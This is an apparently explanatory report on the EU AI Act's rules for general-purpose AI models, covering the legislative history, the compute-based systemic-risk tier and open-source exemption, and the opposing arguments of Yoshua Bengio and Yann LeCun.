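# Bengio, LeCun and the EU's rules for general-purpose AI

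## What do the EU's rules for general-purpose AI require, and why do Bengio and LeCun matter to them?

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is a 2024 law that sets rules for AI in all member states. Most of it concerns particular uses of AI. It bans a few of them and attaches conditions to others, such as deciding who gets credit. But one chapter puts duties on the companies that build general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, however those models are used. Two of the scientists whose research made such models possible disagree about whether such a chapter should exist. Yoshua Bengio argued for it, and then chaired a group that drafted the 2025 code of practice on how to comply. Yann LeCun argued that governments should regulate products rather than the underlying models, and Meta, his employer at the time, refused to sign the code.

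Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and the founder of Mila, an AI research institute in the city. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton for work on neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting very large numbers of internal values. Since 2023 he has spent much of his time on the dangers of AI. He worries most about loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. He doesn't claim to know whether or when this will happen. He argues that legislation is needed because the chance is too large, and the competitive pressure on companies too strong, for voluntary restraint to be enough.

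LeCun is a professor at New York University. He joined Facebook (now Meta) in 2013 to set up its AI research laboratory, and he was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left around the end of 2025 to start a company. He thinks the fear of loss of control is premature at best. He argues that today's large language models, which learn by predicting text, do not really understand the physical world and cannot plan, and that making them bigger will not fix this. He thinks engineers will have to design whatever comes next, and he expects them to make it safe as they go, much as they did with earlier machines. Meta's response to the code was a corporate decision, and LeCun's remarks, which he made in his own name, are poor evidence of the company's reasons.

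Neither Bengio nor LeCun wrote the Act, but Bengio later had a formal role in setting out how companies should apply it. LeCun had no formal role in the process. His influence came from his standing in the field and from his employer's practice of releasing its models for anyone to download.

### How an EU law comes about, and which texts bind

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, made up of national ministers, can each demand changes. A proposal becomes law only when both adopt the same text. They usually settle that text with the Commission in closed negotiations called trilogues. Parliament and the Council then vote in public, usually to approve the deal.

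The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law amending the AI Act, shows how negotiators settle the text of an EU law before the formal votes. They met on 6 May 2026. A week later, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*, the committee of national representatives confirmed the agreement and authorised a letter promising that the Council would approve the text if Parliament adopted it. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council followed on 29 June, according to the preamble of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The AI Act had gone through the same two votes on 13 March and 21 May 2024 (European Parliament and Council, 2024). Anyone who wanted to change what the Act would require of model developers therefore had to do so before those votes, while the negotiators were still bargaining.

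Three documents now govern what developers have to do, and people often confuse them. The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it is binding in full and applies directly in every member state without national legislation. It came into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts start to apply on different dates.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 10 July 2025 is voluntary. A company that adheres to it can use it to show the Commission that it complies with the Act. A company that does not adhere to it has the same duties under the Act but more to explain, because it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

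Signing the code gives a company a recognised way to comply with the Act, but the Commission can still find that the company has breached it. The code carries no presumption of conformity. Under EU product law, this presumption means that authorities assume a manufacturer meets the legal requirements covered by a harmonised standard (a technical norm that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request) if it follows that standard. The European Parliament and Council stated in 2026 that the code lacks this presumption, in a recital (one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law) that describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect".

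The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets what the Act counts as a general-purpose model, who counts as its provider, and when an exemption applies. They are dated 18 July, eight days after the code. The Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines states that they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so in practice a company that disagrees with them has to be ready to argue its case, ultimately in court.

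### Which models and which companies

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can be built into many different products. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. In the 2023 negotiations, people mostly used the term "foundation model" for roughly the same thing.

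Generality is hard to measure, so the guidelines offer a rule of thumb based on training compute, the number of arithmetic steps used to train a model. These steps are counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. If training took more than 10²³ FLOP and the model can generate language, or images or video from text, the Commission will normally treat it as general-purpose. It describes 10²³ as typical for a model with one billion parameters, the adjustable internal values of a neural network, trained on a large dataset. There are exceptions for broad models trained with less compute, which can still count as general-purpose, and for narrow models trained with more, which can fall outside the definition. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that Luiza Jarovsky, who writes on AI governance,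 thought the exception for narrow models was probably the most important passage in the guidelines.

The duties fall on the provider, which is the company or person that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether or not it is based in the EU. A provider can place a model on the market by selling access over the internet, offering it as a free download, or including it in an app. The European Commission also counts a model that a company runs only internally, if that use is essential to a service it sells to others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

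Many businesses fine-tune somebody else's model, meaning they train it a little further for their own purposes. The Commission does not want all of them to count as providers, so under its guidelines a business becomes one only if its fine-tuning uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. Even then, it only has to document its own changes and the data it added. For a large model, a third is an enormous amount of compute, as the figures below show, and hardly any customer of a model developer will come near it.

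### What every provider owes, and what only some do

The Act has two tiers of duties. The lower tier, in Article 53, applies to general-purpose models of every size. The European Commission's *Article 53* page, which shows the law as amended up to 27 July 2026, lists four duties.

A provider must write technical documentation and keep it up to date. The documentation must cover the model's architecture and data, how the provider trained and tested the model, the evaluation results, and the computing resources and energy that training used. The provider must give it to the AI Office on request. The AI Office is the Commission department that supervises providers of general-purpose models, and legally it is the Commission itself.

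The provider must also give a separate set of documents to downstream developers, the firms that build products on top of the model, without waiting for a request. These firms need to know what the model can and cannot do, partly because they have their own duties under the Act. The provider can withhold trade secrets, but the law sets out the minimum the documents must contain.

The provider also needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for finding and respecting opt-outs with up-to-date technology. EU law lets companies copy works they can lawfully access in order to mine them for data, unless the rightholder has opted out of that use.

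Last, the provider must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training, using a template from the AI Office. This is the only one of the four documents that the public gets to read.

A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it, and all providers must cooperate with the authorities. Some openly licensed models are exempt from part of this list.

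Apart from the copyright policy, these duties require developers to document information and share it. Article 53 sets no safety standard that a model must meet. A developer could fulfil all four duties with a model that performs badly on every safety test, as long as the documentation reports the results honestly.

The upper tier deals with safety and applies only to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The risk must come from capabilities at the level of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, in a form that can spread at scale. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 110* gives examples, starting with major accidents and disruption of critical sectors, and lists a model's autonomy and access to tools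 among the factors that influence the risk. Examples in the European Commission's explanatory document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) include easier development of chemical or biological weapons and "unintended issues of control over autonomous general-purpose AI models". Loss of control is Bengio's central worry, and the Commission treats it as a risk that the law covers.

Article 55 adds four duties for the providers of these models, on top of everything in Article 53. In the text of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* they run roughly as follows:

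- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at the level of the Union, whether they come from developing the model, from placing it on the market or from its use;
- track and document serious incidents and possible remedies, and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
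- protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on with adequate cybersecurity, so that nobody steals it, for instance.

The list doesn't specify any particular test or what level of risk would be too high, and it doesn't require anyone's approval before release. Two companies could read "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" in good faith and end up with very different safety programmes. The safety and security chapter of the code of practice supplies the missing detail. The drafting of this voluntary code drew so much attention because most of the practical content of Article 55 was still open when the Act became law.

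The Act leaves research models out of its definition, so a laboratory that never releases anything has no duties under this chapter. But once a company intends to put a large model on the EU market, its duties cover risks that arise while it is still developing the model. The exemption for research models fits LeCun's view that the law should keep out of research and development, but the duties that apply during development conflict with it.

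### Where the line between the tiers runs

Article 51 sets the criteria for the upper tier. Models are classified by capability because, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 111*, systemic risks come from particularly high capabilities. The European Commission's *Article 51* page says a model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to that.

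Capabilities are hard to measure, and companies would like to know how a model will be classified before they finish it. The law therefore also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations. That is a hundred times the 10²³ at which the Commission normally starts to regard a model as general-purpose.

Engineers estimate training compute with a simple formula:

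training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. To process one token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how each parameter should change in response takes about four more, which gives the six in the formula. The formula omits some smaller computations and covers only the main training run, whereas the law counts cumulative compute, including further training before release.

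Meta's Llama 3.1 models are a good example because Meta published the numbers needed for the formula, though the models date from 2024 and are well behind today's best systems. The largest has 405 billion parameters, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) puts its training data at 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times 405 billion times 15.6 trillion is about 3.8 × 10²⁵, which matches the total reported in the paper. For the smaller version with 70 billion parameters, Meta gives a figure of about 15 trillion tokens. The table also includes a small model used as an illustration in the Commission's guidelines, with figures from PPC Land.

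| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Share of the 10²⁵ threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small example from the guidelines | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10²² | under 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | about 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 380% |

The 405-billion-parameter model is therefore presumed to need the full set of duties and the 70-billion one isn't, though the same company released both in the same year. The amount of training data matters as well as size. Meta could have pushed the 70-billion model over the line by training it on about 24 trillion tokens, and the larger one would have stayed under with 4 trillion. Under the fine-tuning rule, a business that adapts the largest Llama would have to use more than a third of the original 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations before the Commission regarded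 it as a provider. That is about 1.3 × 10²⁵, which is above the systemic-risk threshold itself.

Training compute can also be estimated from hardware use. In another example in the guidelines, a language model with one billion parameters that took 370,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia's H100 processors comes out at 6.5 × 10²³ operations. By the formula above, a model that small would have needed about 108 trillion training tokens to reach that figure, about seven times what Meta used for its largest Llama. Either the two methods give very different results for small models, or a good part of the chip time went on work that the formula leaves out. The choice of method doesn't matter for a model at 380% of the threshold, but it could decide the tier of one at 90%.

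### Arguing a model out, and putting one in

A provider has to tell the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold. According to the Commission's *Article 52* page, the two weeks can start earlier, as soon as it becomes known that a model will meet the condition. A company that has budgeted for a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations knows this long before the model exists.

Along with the notification, the provider may argue that its model should stay in the lower tier. The Act requires it to show that the model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk even though it meets the condition. The European Commission's FAQ is somewhat more generous and lets a provider argue that its model isn't as capable as the most advanced ones. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. If it rejects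 the argument, they apply from the day the model crossed the threshold, so a provider that does nothing while it waits for an answer is taking a risk.

The generous reading matters more every year because the most advanced models keep improving while the threshold stays at 10²⁵. A model that just clears it today may be far behind the leaders. Under Article 51, the Commission must adjust the thresholds when progress in algorithms or hardware makes this necessary. It can do so by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months (they can extend the period by another three). In the text as it stood at the end of July 2026, the figure was still 10²⁵. Until that changes, a developer of a large but middling model depends on the Commission's willingness to consider its arguments.

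The Commission can also move a model below the threshold into the upper tier, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises it. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII*, the criteria, set out in an annex to the Act, begin with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset and the compute. The European Commission said in 2024 that it wanted this power because a model under the threshold may still pose systemic risks through its reach, or through scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. A provider that objects must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give new reasons. The Commission must publish an up-to-date list of all models with systemic risk.

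Compute is a crude measure, and the drafters evidently knew it, because they let developers contest a model's classification, allowed models below the threshold to be added, and required the threshold to be updated when necessary. Compute is practical to use because developers know the figure in advance and regulators don't have to decide which capabilities are dangerous. A critic can fairly say that failing to distinguish dangerous capabilities is also the measure's weakness.

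### What the 2026 amendments left alone

The Digital Omnibus was published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It amended dozens of articles of the AI Act but left Articles 51 to 55 unchanged, so the two tiers, the threshold and the ways around it remain as Parliament and Council adopted them in 2024.

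The only change to nearby provisions concerns codes of practice. Under the original Article 56, the Commission could formally approve a code through an implementing act, a binding decision on how to carry out a law. The European Parliament and Council removed that power, reasoning that codes have too little legal effect to need formal approval. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. However, Article 53 still refers to providers who do not adhere to an "approved" code.

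The Omnibus did delay the rules for high-risk AI systems, the part of the Act that regulates what people do with AI in fields such as credit. These rules should have applied from August 2026, but Parliament and Council postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The Omnibus did not delay the duties on model providers, which have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers for breaches since 2 August 2026. Only models that were already on the market before August 2025 have longer, until 2 August 2027, and these include both Llama models in the table. The main rules on uses will therefore take effect more than a year after Europe began enforcing the part of the Act that LeCun objected to.

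## How did Bengio and LeCun take opposite sides while the law was being negotiated?

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 did not include the chapter on models. It regulated AI by use, with stricter rules for uses that could do more harm. Timing is the likely reason, according to *A law for foundation models*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website. Officials prepared the draft around 2019 and 2020, when foundation models were still a niche, and they took their method from EU product safety law. That method starts from a product's purpose, and a model that can write advertisements, summarise medical notes and draft computer code has no specific purpose.

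National governments began to fill the gap. The presidency of the Council rotates among the member states every six months, and the country that holds it drafts the Council's compromise texts. Slovenia held it in the second half of 2021 and added an article on general-purpose AI. France held it next and, on 13 May 2022, proposed replacing that article with new ones, according to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022). The new articles placed some of the Act's duties on providers of general-purpose systems "which may be used as high risk AI systems", with image and speech recognition given as examples. OpenAI released ChatGPT about six months later, in November 2022.

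The negotiating position the Council agreed at the end of 2022 still covered general-purpose systems. Mozilla objected in *The AI Act and Foundation Models Considerations for Trilogue* that a developer could avoid responsibility with a standard disclaimer ruling out high-risk uses.

In June 2023, Parliament went further and voted to impose duties on the developers of foundation models, regardless of how the models were later used. According to The Innovator's *News In Context*, the main duties would have required developers to prevent and reduce risks, give usable documentation to companies that built on their models, and have independent experts test each model before release and regularly afterwards. Developers of open-weight models would still have had these duties. Parliament wanted to exempt open-source software from some rules, but Stability AI complained in *Grassroots innovation in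 open models suggested amendments to the AI Act* that the binding text left models out of that exemption.

### The letter LeCun signed

Later that month, more than 150 executives and researchers published an open letter, *Artificial Intelligence: Europe's chance to rejoin the technological avant-garde*. The chief executives of Siemens, Renault and Deutsche Telekom signed it. So did Cédric O, France's digital minister until the year before, and the three founders of Mistral AI, a new Paris company that builds language models. LeCun also signed, listing Meta and New York University as his affiliations.

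The signatories objected that Parliament would heavily regulate foundation models "regardless of their use cases". A developer would have the same duties whether its customers used the model to write birthday cards or to screen job applicants. They predicted that compliance costs and liability risks would be disproportionate, innovative companies would move abroad, investors would pull out of European models, and Europe would fall behind the United States in productivity.

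The same signatories also accepted a good deal of regulation, though some people cite the letter as a plain rejection of the Act. Their "requirements that must be enforced" included a duty of care in developing models, standard labels for AI-generated content, and safety testing before new models come out. They wanted the law to state only broad principles. A dedicated EU body of experts would turn these into rules, in dialogue with industry, and keep adapting the rules as the technology and its risks became clearer.

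Taken literally, that proposes compulsory safety tests on models, enforced by a European regulator. But the German version, *Künstliche Intelligenz*, is softer. It has transparency in the development process where the English has a duty of care, and it describes testing and the other measures as matters that must of course be examined, without mentioning enforcement. The same people signed both versions, so it would be unfair to hold any one signatory too strictly to the English wording.

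A person could sign the letter and still want rules for models. Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, signed it too, but that December Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models, counted him among the academics who thought requirements on the models essential. When the negotiators finished, Hacker (2023) congratulated the lawmakers who had "stayed strong" in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, but criticised how they had treated foundation models and open source.

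LeCun's own posts are better evidence of his views. A third party collected them on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. The collection seems to date from around October and November 2023, since several posts comment on the American executive order on AI and the British AI summit of those weeks. LeCun wrote that he was "not anti-regulation" and that regulating the deployment of products was useful for guaranteeing safety, but he was "very much against" regulating research and development, and against any rule that would make open-source AI illegal or difficult.

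LeCun objected in particular to thresholds of compute or model size, which he called arbitrary. As a warning, he recalled in one post that export controls had once applied to computers above a certain speed, and that in 2000 the PlayStation 2, a games console, exceeded the limit. He also endorsed an essay by a colleague at New York University who argued that regulating AI research would require unacceptable policing of what people do with their own computers.

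LeCun's larger worry was that regulating open research could leave a few companies in control of AI. He gave this warning in a post directed at Hinton, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, according to The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*. Gizmodo reported that he also compared regulating AI at this stage to regulating jet airlines before anyone had invented them.

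These posts don't fit the letter perfectly. A duty of care "in model development" looks much like a rule about development. LeCun could reply that a model becomes a product once a company releases it, and that he only wanted to protect the work that comes before. That works well enough for a model that a company sells, but it is less clear what he would say about one that Meta puts online for anyone to download. He tended to discuss such releases as open research, while the Act treats them as placing a model on the market.

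### The deadlock of November 2023

Spain took over the Council presidency in July 2023 and had to find terms that both Parliament and the governments could accept. It proposed dividing the models into tiers. The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023) describes the version Spain circulated before the negotiating session of 24 October. All foundation models would have to meet transparency requirements. "Very capable" models, identified by the compute used to train them, would face further requirements, including testing by vetted outsiders. Extra rules would also apply to general-purpose systems with very large numbers of users.

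Negotiators had agreed on a tiered approach at a political trilogue, according to ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation*. The agreement then broke down. The three largest EU economies went to the Spanish presidency to demand a different approach, and Parliament's officials walked out of a meeting in protest, Brussels Signal (2023) reported.

On 18 November 2023, Italy, France and Germany circulated a joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*. They argued that the Act regulates the application of AI and not the technology, because "the inherent risks" lie in the application. For foundation models they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", a phrase Rinke quoted in *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation*.

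The three governments proposed that developers publish data sheets for their models, covering their intended uses and the results of bias studies, and that a European body draw up guidelines. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* adds that authorities could impose sanctions only after repeated breaches of the code. Under this scheme, a developer would therefore have faced no sanction for its first serious failure. Parliament's text would have put enforceable duties in the law from the start.

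All three governments wanted the code to bind small developers as well as large ones. An earlier idea was to bind only the big providers, most of them American, but The Decoder reports that the governments feared customers would then trust small European providers less. This was an odd position for opponents of legal duties, because they were assuming that customers value a supplier more when it is held to rules. Bengio's side soon made the same assumption when arguing for the law.

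Meyer (2023), in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, pointed to two companies to explain why France turned against rules it had helped to start. Germany's government enthusiastically supported Aleph Alpha, a German developer of language models with money from SAP and Bosch. In France, Cédric O, a close ally of President Emmanuel Macron, was leading the lobbying for Mistral. He had a stake in the company's success because he had helped found it. O wrote on LinkedIn that regulating foundation models could be "the final nail in the coffin" for Europe's technological sovereignty.

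The commercial interests are clear, but that explanation fits Mistral better than Aleph Alpha. In October, Aleph Alpha had joined the European AI Forum in a statement that rejected Spain's compute criterion but accepted fairly heavy duties. All developers would document their models and have their own staff carry out adversarial testing, known as internal red-teaming. Developers of closed models would also need outside red-teamers and, after release, compliance checks by independent auditors. A few weeks later, the German government asked for much lighter duties. Aleph Alpha may have said something different in private, but in public the government was more hostile to binding rules than the national champion it was supposed to be protecting.

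European businesses also disagreed with one another. The German and French industry federations opposed the tiers, and DIGITALEUROPE (2023), a technology trade association, claimed that nobody could measure whether a model was "high-impact". The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, wanted requirements on foundation models, as Stanford CRFM noted. Its members mostly buy models or build on them. Duties on model developers raise costs for Mistral but protect firms that have to vouch for products containing another company's model.

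Parliament's negotiators rejected the joint paper. Axel Voss, a German conservative, replied that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, "which is exactly what we ask for in the AI Act". The next trilogue was due on 6 December, and European elections were coming in June 2024. If the negotiators failed to agree, the whole Act might be delayed until the next Parliament, including the undisputed parts about uses of AI.

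### What Bengio and his allies argued

Bengio had already described an exemption for foundation models as contrary to "the European values of protecting the public". On 27 November he joined thirteen other specialists in an op-ed in *Le Monde*. Bengio, Chatila and Miailhe (2023), in *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l’intelligence artificielle*, made their case mostly in terms of industry. (Raja Chatila is a French roboticist, and Nicolas Miailhe founded The Future Society, a think tank on AI policy.)

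They wrote that foundation models are notoriously unreliable and that even their designers do not understand exactly how they work. Yet thousands of European companies were going to build on them. If the Act regulated only the finished systems, a car maker or a hospital supplier would be responsible for faults in a model that it hadn't trained and couldn't fix, while the model's developer would not be. They thought this would be unfair and would harm industries, such as aeronautics, whose reputation depends on reliable components. They argued that compliance with a European law would serve as a label of trust for Europe's new model developers, and that a voluntary code would be inadequate because nobody could be sure that companies would follow it.

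Loss of control is almost absent from the op-ed. Bengio and his co-signatories mentioned disinformation, fraud, cybersecurity accidents and threats to democracy. I suspect most readers of *Le Monde* would have found these risks easier to believe, and fourteen people could sign the op-ed without agreeing about the more distant dangers. A reader could therefore accept the whole case without sharing Bengio's fears about superhuman AI.

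Two open letters followed, signed by Bengio, Hinton and Russell, among others. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, also signed, and reproduced long passages from the letters in *Give me compromise, or give me chaos*. In the letter to the German government, the signatories argued that only the providers of foundation models could deal comprehensively with the models' inherent risks, because only the providers knew the training data, the design of the safeguards and the likely weaknesses. They wrote that severe risks that providers failed to mitigate in the model "won't be mitigated at all". They also rejected self-regulation because a single unsafe model could endanger the public, even if most companies behaved well.

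Marcus thought that events at OpenAI had just illustrated the point. The company's board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November, and most of the board was gone within days. In a letter of 20 November, Marcus (2023) told European leaders that they could not rely purely on companies to regulate AI when the companies' own governance could be "deeply conflicted". His example was a single unusual company, though it was the leading one.

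In the other letter, the signatories answered the complaint about cost. They argued that training the most powerful models takes so many resources that the rules would cover "fewer than 20 regulated entities in the world", each capitalised at more than 100 million dollars. Thousands of European companies would use the models and benefit from the duties imposed on those few entities.

The number applies to the upper tier of the Spanish compromise. Parliament had voted for duties on every foundation model, and far more than twenty organisations build those, so the figure did not support Parliament's text. It was also an estimate for late 2023. If the compute threshold stays fixed, more developers will cross it as chips get cheaper and training runs get larger. Bengio wrote in an email, which Marcus paraphrased, that the criterion was imperfect and would need refining, but that some criterion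 was far better than no coverage at all.

The best public estimate of the costs came from researchers at Stanford CRFM, who proposed two tiers of their own and went through the lower one item by item. They judged that most disclosures would cost a developer almost nothing, because it already knew its model's size, compute and permitted uses. They expected "some cost" for describing data sources, summarising the data, and setting out risks and mitigations. These informal judgments left out legal fees, and a copyright dispute could make the data items expensive. For the upper tier, the researchers couldn't name a figure with any confidence, and argued only that it would be small compared with the cost of building such a model. The opponents' claim of disproportionate cost was therefore weak for the disclosures and untested for the safety duties, which mattered most to Bengio.

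### Is a model like a programming language?

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, took the opposing view. He argued that "we cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage", in a statement that Willison (2023), a software developer and blogger, quoted on 16 November. He pointed out that people can write malware in the programming language C, and that governments respond by banning malware and strengthening networks, not by regulating C. Mensch regarded language models as a more abstract way of programming a computer than C, and saw nothing in their behaviour that called for a different approach.

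He had a good point about how harm happens. A model that ranks job applicants unfairly does harm in a firm's recruiting department, and somebody has to check it there, with that firm's vacancies and applicants. The developer can't foresee every such use. A law against a harmful use also applies whichever model the offender picked, including one too small to meet any threshold or one from outside Europe. Similarly, a well-secured network is harder to break into with any tool.

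But a C program does what the programmer writes. The language's rules are public, and when a program goes wrong, the programmer can usually find the line responsible. A language model's behaviour comes from training rather than line-by-line instructions. The customer never sees the data and choices that went into that training, and the model can have abilities that the developer didn't plan. A company that builds on the model can filter its answers or have a person review them, but it can't find out why the model invents facts and correct the fault. *Protect the EU AI Act*, from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangers from advanced AI, similarly argues that biased training data will increase discriminatory outputs whatever the product developers do.

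The engine comparison is not much help to Mensch either. Aviation authorities certify aircraft engines separately from the aircraft, for roughly the reason that Bengio gave: an airline can't fix a design flaw in a turbine. (The authorities do at least know that the engine is going on an aircraft, which is more than anyone knows about a language model.)

Bengio's side also overstated its case by claiming that risks go entirely unmitigated if the provider ignores them. A bank can still refuse to let a model approve loans, and the police can still prosecute a fraudster. The claim that only providers have the necessary access also fits closed models much better than open ones. Anyone can download a model with open weights, test it and retrain it, though usually without seeing the original data. Once the weights are out, the developer can't take them back or watch what people do with them. LeCun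 would conclude that outsiders can find and fix the flaws, but one could equally conclude that the developer's only chance to catch a dangerous ability is before release, and that the law should therefore require a test then.

I think the comparison with C fails as an argument against placing any duties on models, because the developer holds so much of what a buyer needs to know. It is more convincing as a warning that model rules do little about a recruiting tool that a careless firm bought and never checked. But someone who wants help with a cyberattack would ignore rules on uses. The Act ended up with both kinds of rule, which deal with different failures.

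### Were the model rules "added late in the text"?

A few days after the December deal, LeCun wrote "Added late in the text" in a post about the Act. In *Meta's Chief AI Officer is lying about the EU AI Act*, Marcus read this as a claim that someone had slipped in the regulation of foundation models at the last minute, and he accused LeCun of a flagrant lie. Marcus wrote that the first mention came from the French government in mid-May 2022.

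Marcus was right about France, though if anything he put the date too late. The French deleted a Slovenian article on general-purpose AI that was already in the draft. In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, BSA, a software trade association, and about a dozen other groups responded to the French proposal in *A Balanced Approach to General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act*.

But the rules that France proposed in 2022 were quite different from the ones in the deal:

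| Date | Text | What it contained on general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | Nothing explicit; rules for uses of AI |
| Second half of 2021 | Slovenian presidency draft | An article on general-purpose AI |
| May 2022 | French presidency draft | Some duties for general-purpose systems that could serve high-risk uses |
| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Duties for all foundation models, whatever their use |
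| October 2023 | Spanish presidency plan | Tiers based on compute and on numbers of users |
| December 2023 | Political deal | Two tiers, a compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations, an exemption for some open models |

The French text still regulated AI by use, covering general-purpose systems because someone might put them to a high-risk use. Duties on foundation models themselves, regardless of any high-risk use, date from Parliament's work in 2023. The tiers appeared that autumn, and negotiators settled the threshold only at the end, more than two and a half years after the Commission's proposal.

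LeCun's five words don't make clear which of these he meant by "late". The claim is wrong if he meant the idea of regulating general-purpose AI, and correct if he meant the compute threshold, which is the part he had been attacking that autumn. If he meant the duties on foundation models, it depends on whether June 2023 counts as late in a process that ended that December. If he was being careful, he can't have meant that those duties came as a surprise in the final days, because he had signed a letter against them almost six months earlier.

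Marcus had the stronger factual argument, but the dates do not support the charge of lying. Neither man mentioned a more awkward fact for the French government, that it had proposed duties on general-purpose AI in 2022 and was leading the resistance to them by late 2023.

### What each side got in the deal

In late November, the Commission proposed a compromise text that replaced the term "foundation models" with "general-purpose AI models". Makers of the most powerful models would have to document them and accept official monitoring, which Meyer thought weak compared with Parliament's demands. Negotiators went further than the Commission's text in the last session, which began on 6 December, and reached a deal on 8 December.

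The agreement nearly failed. On 11 December, at an event in Toulouse, Macron said that regulating AI in this way was "not a good idea", according to Brussels Signal's *EU’s AI regulation framework ‘not a good idea’, Macron says* (2023). Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, complained on 27 December that the hurdles for large foundation models would disadvantage newcomers. But France, Germany and Italy needed a fourth member state to block the Act, according to Akin Gump's *Germany, France, and Italy to Agree on Common Position*. The Council approved the law in May 2024.

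Bengio's side won the main argument, because the law puts binding duties on developers regardless of how their customers use the models. But the compromise dropped most of what Parliament had wanted for ordinary models, since the safety duties apply only to the upper tier. The law also does not generally require the regular tests by independent experts that Parliament had wanted; Article 55 makes providers responsible for evaluating their own models. The law also uses the criterion that Bengio had called imperfect.

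Europe now regulates models by a compute threshold, which is almost exactly what LeCun had told governments not to do. Others disliked the measure too. Google (2023) had wanted any extra tier to depend on tests of what models can do, and Stanford CRFM's researchers preferred to look at a model's impact on society, for instance through its number of users.

In practice his side did better than that suggests. The Act exempts research models that never reach the market, and it keeps the idea of a code, though no longer as a replacement for binding duties. It even resembles the June 2023 letter in some ways, with general wording in Article 55 and the AI Office supervising how developers apply it. A signatory who had seriously meant the English text could have accepted much of this.

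The largest concession was on open models. In the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), dated 6 December, negotiators exempted models with public weights and a free and open-source licence from most of the Act. Parliament's June text had contained no such exemption for models. Observers at first struggled to tell how far the exemption went. Stanford HAI's *Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023), published within days of the deal, said that open models trained with less than 10²⁵ operations "appear to be exempted".

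## How much does the open-source exemption exempt?

The exemption covers less than the first reactions to the deal suggested. The provider of an open model below the compute threshold is exempt from two of the four duties in Article 53 and doesn't need a representative in the EU. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider has the same duties as the provider of a closed model. Whether a model counts as open depends largely on its licence, and the Commission's interpretation excludes the licence of Meta's Llama models.

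### What open-source groups asked for in 2023

While Parliament was still working on its text, people who release models openly began to worry about it. LAION, a non-profit that publishes large datasets and models, gathered support from research institutes, professors and a German industry association for its *An Open Letter to the European Parliament*. Neither Bengio nor LeCun is listed as a supporter, but Irina Rish, a core member of Bengio's institute Mila, is.

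The signatories wanted rules proportionate to risk, public supercomputers for open research, and a law that open developers could reasonably comply with. They wrote that lawmakers should, "where appropriate", exempt open models from rules meant for closed models that companies offer as a service. They defined an open release as one that included the training data and training code as well as the finished model, which is much more openness than lawmakers later required.

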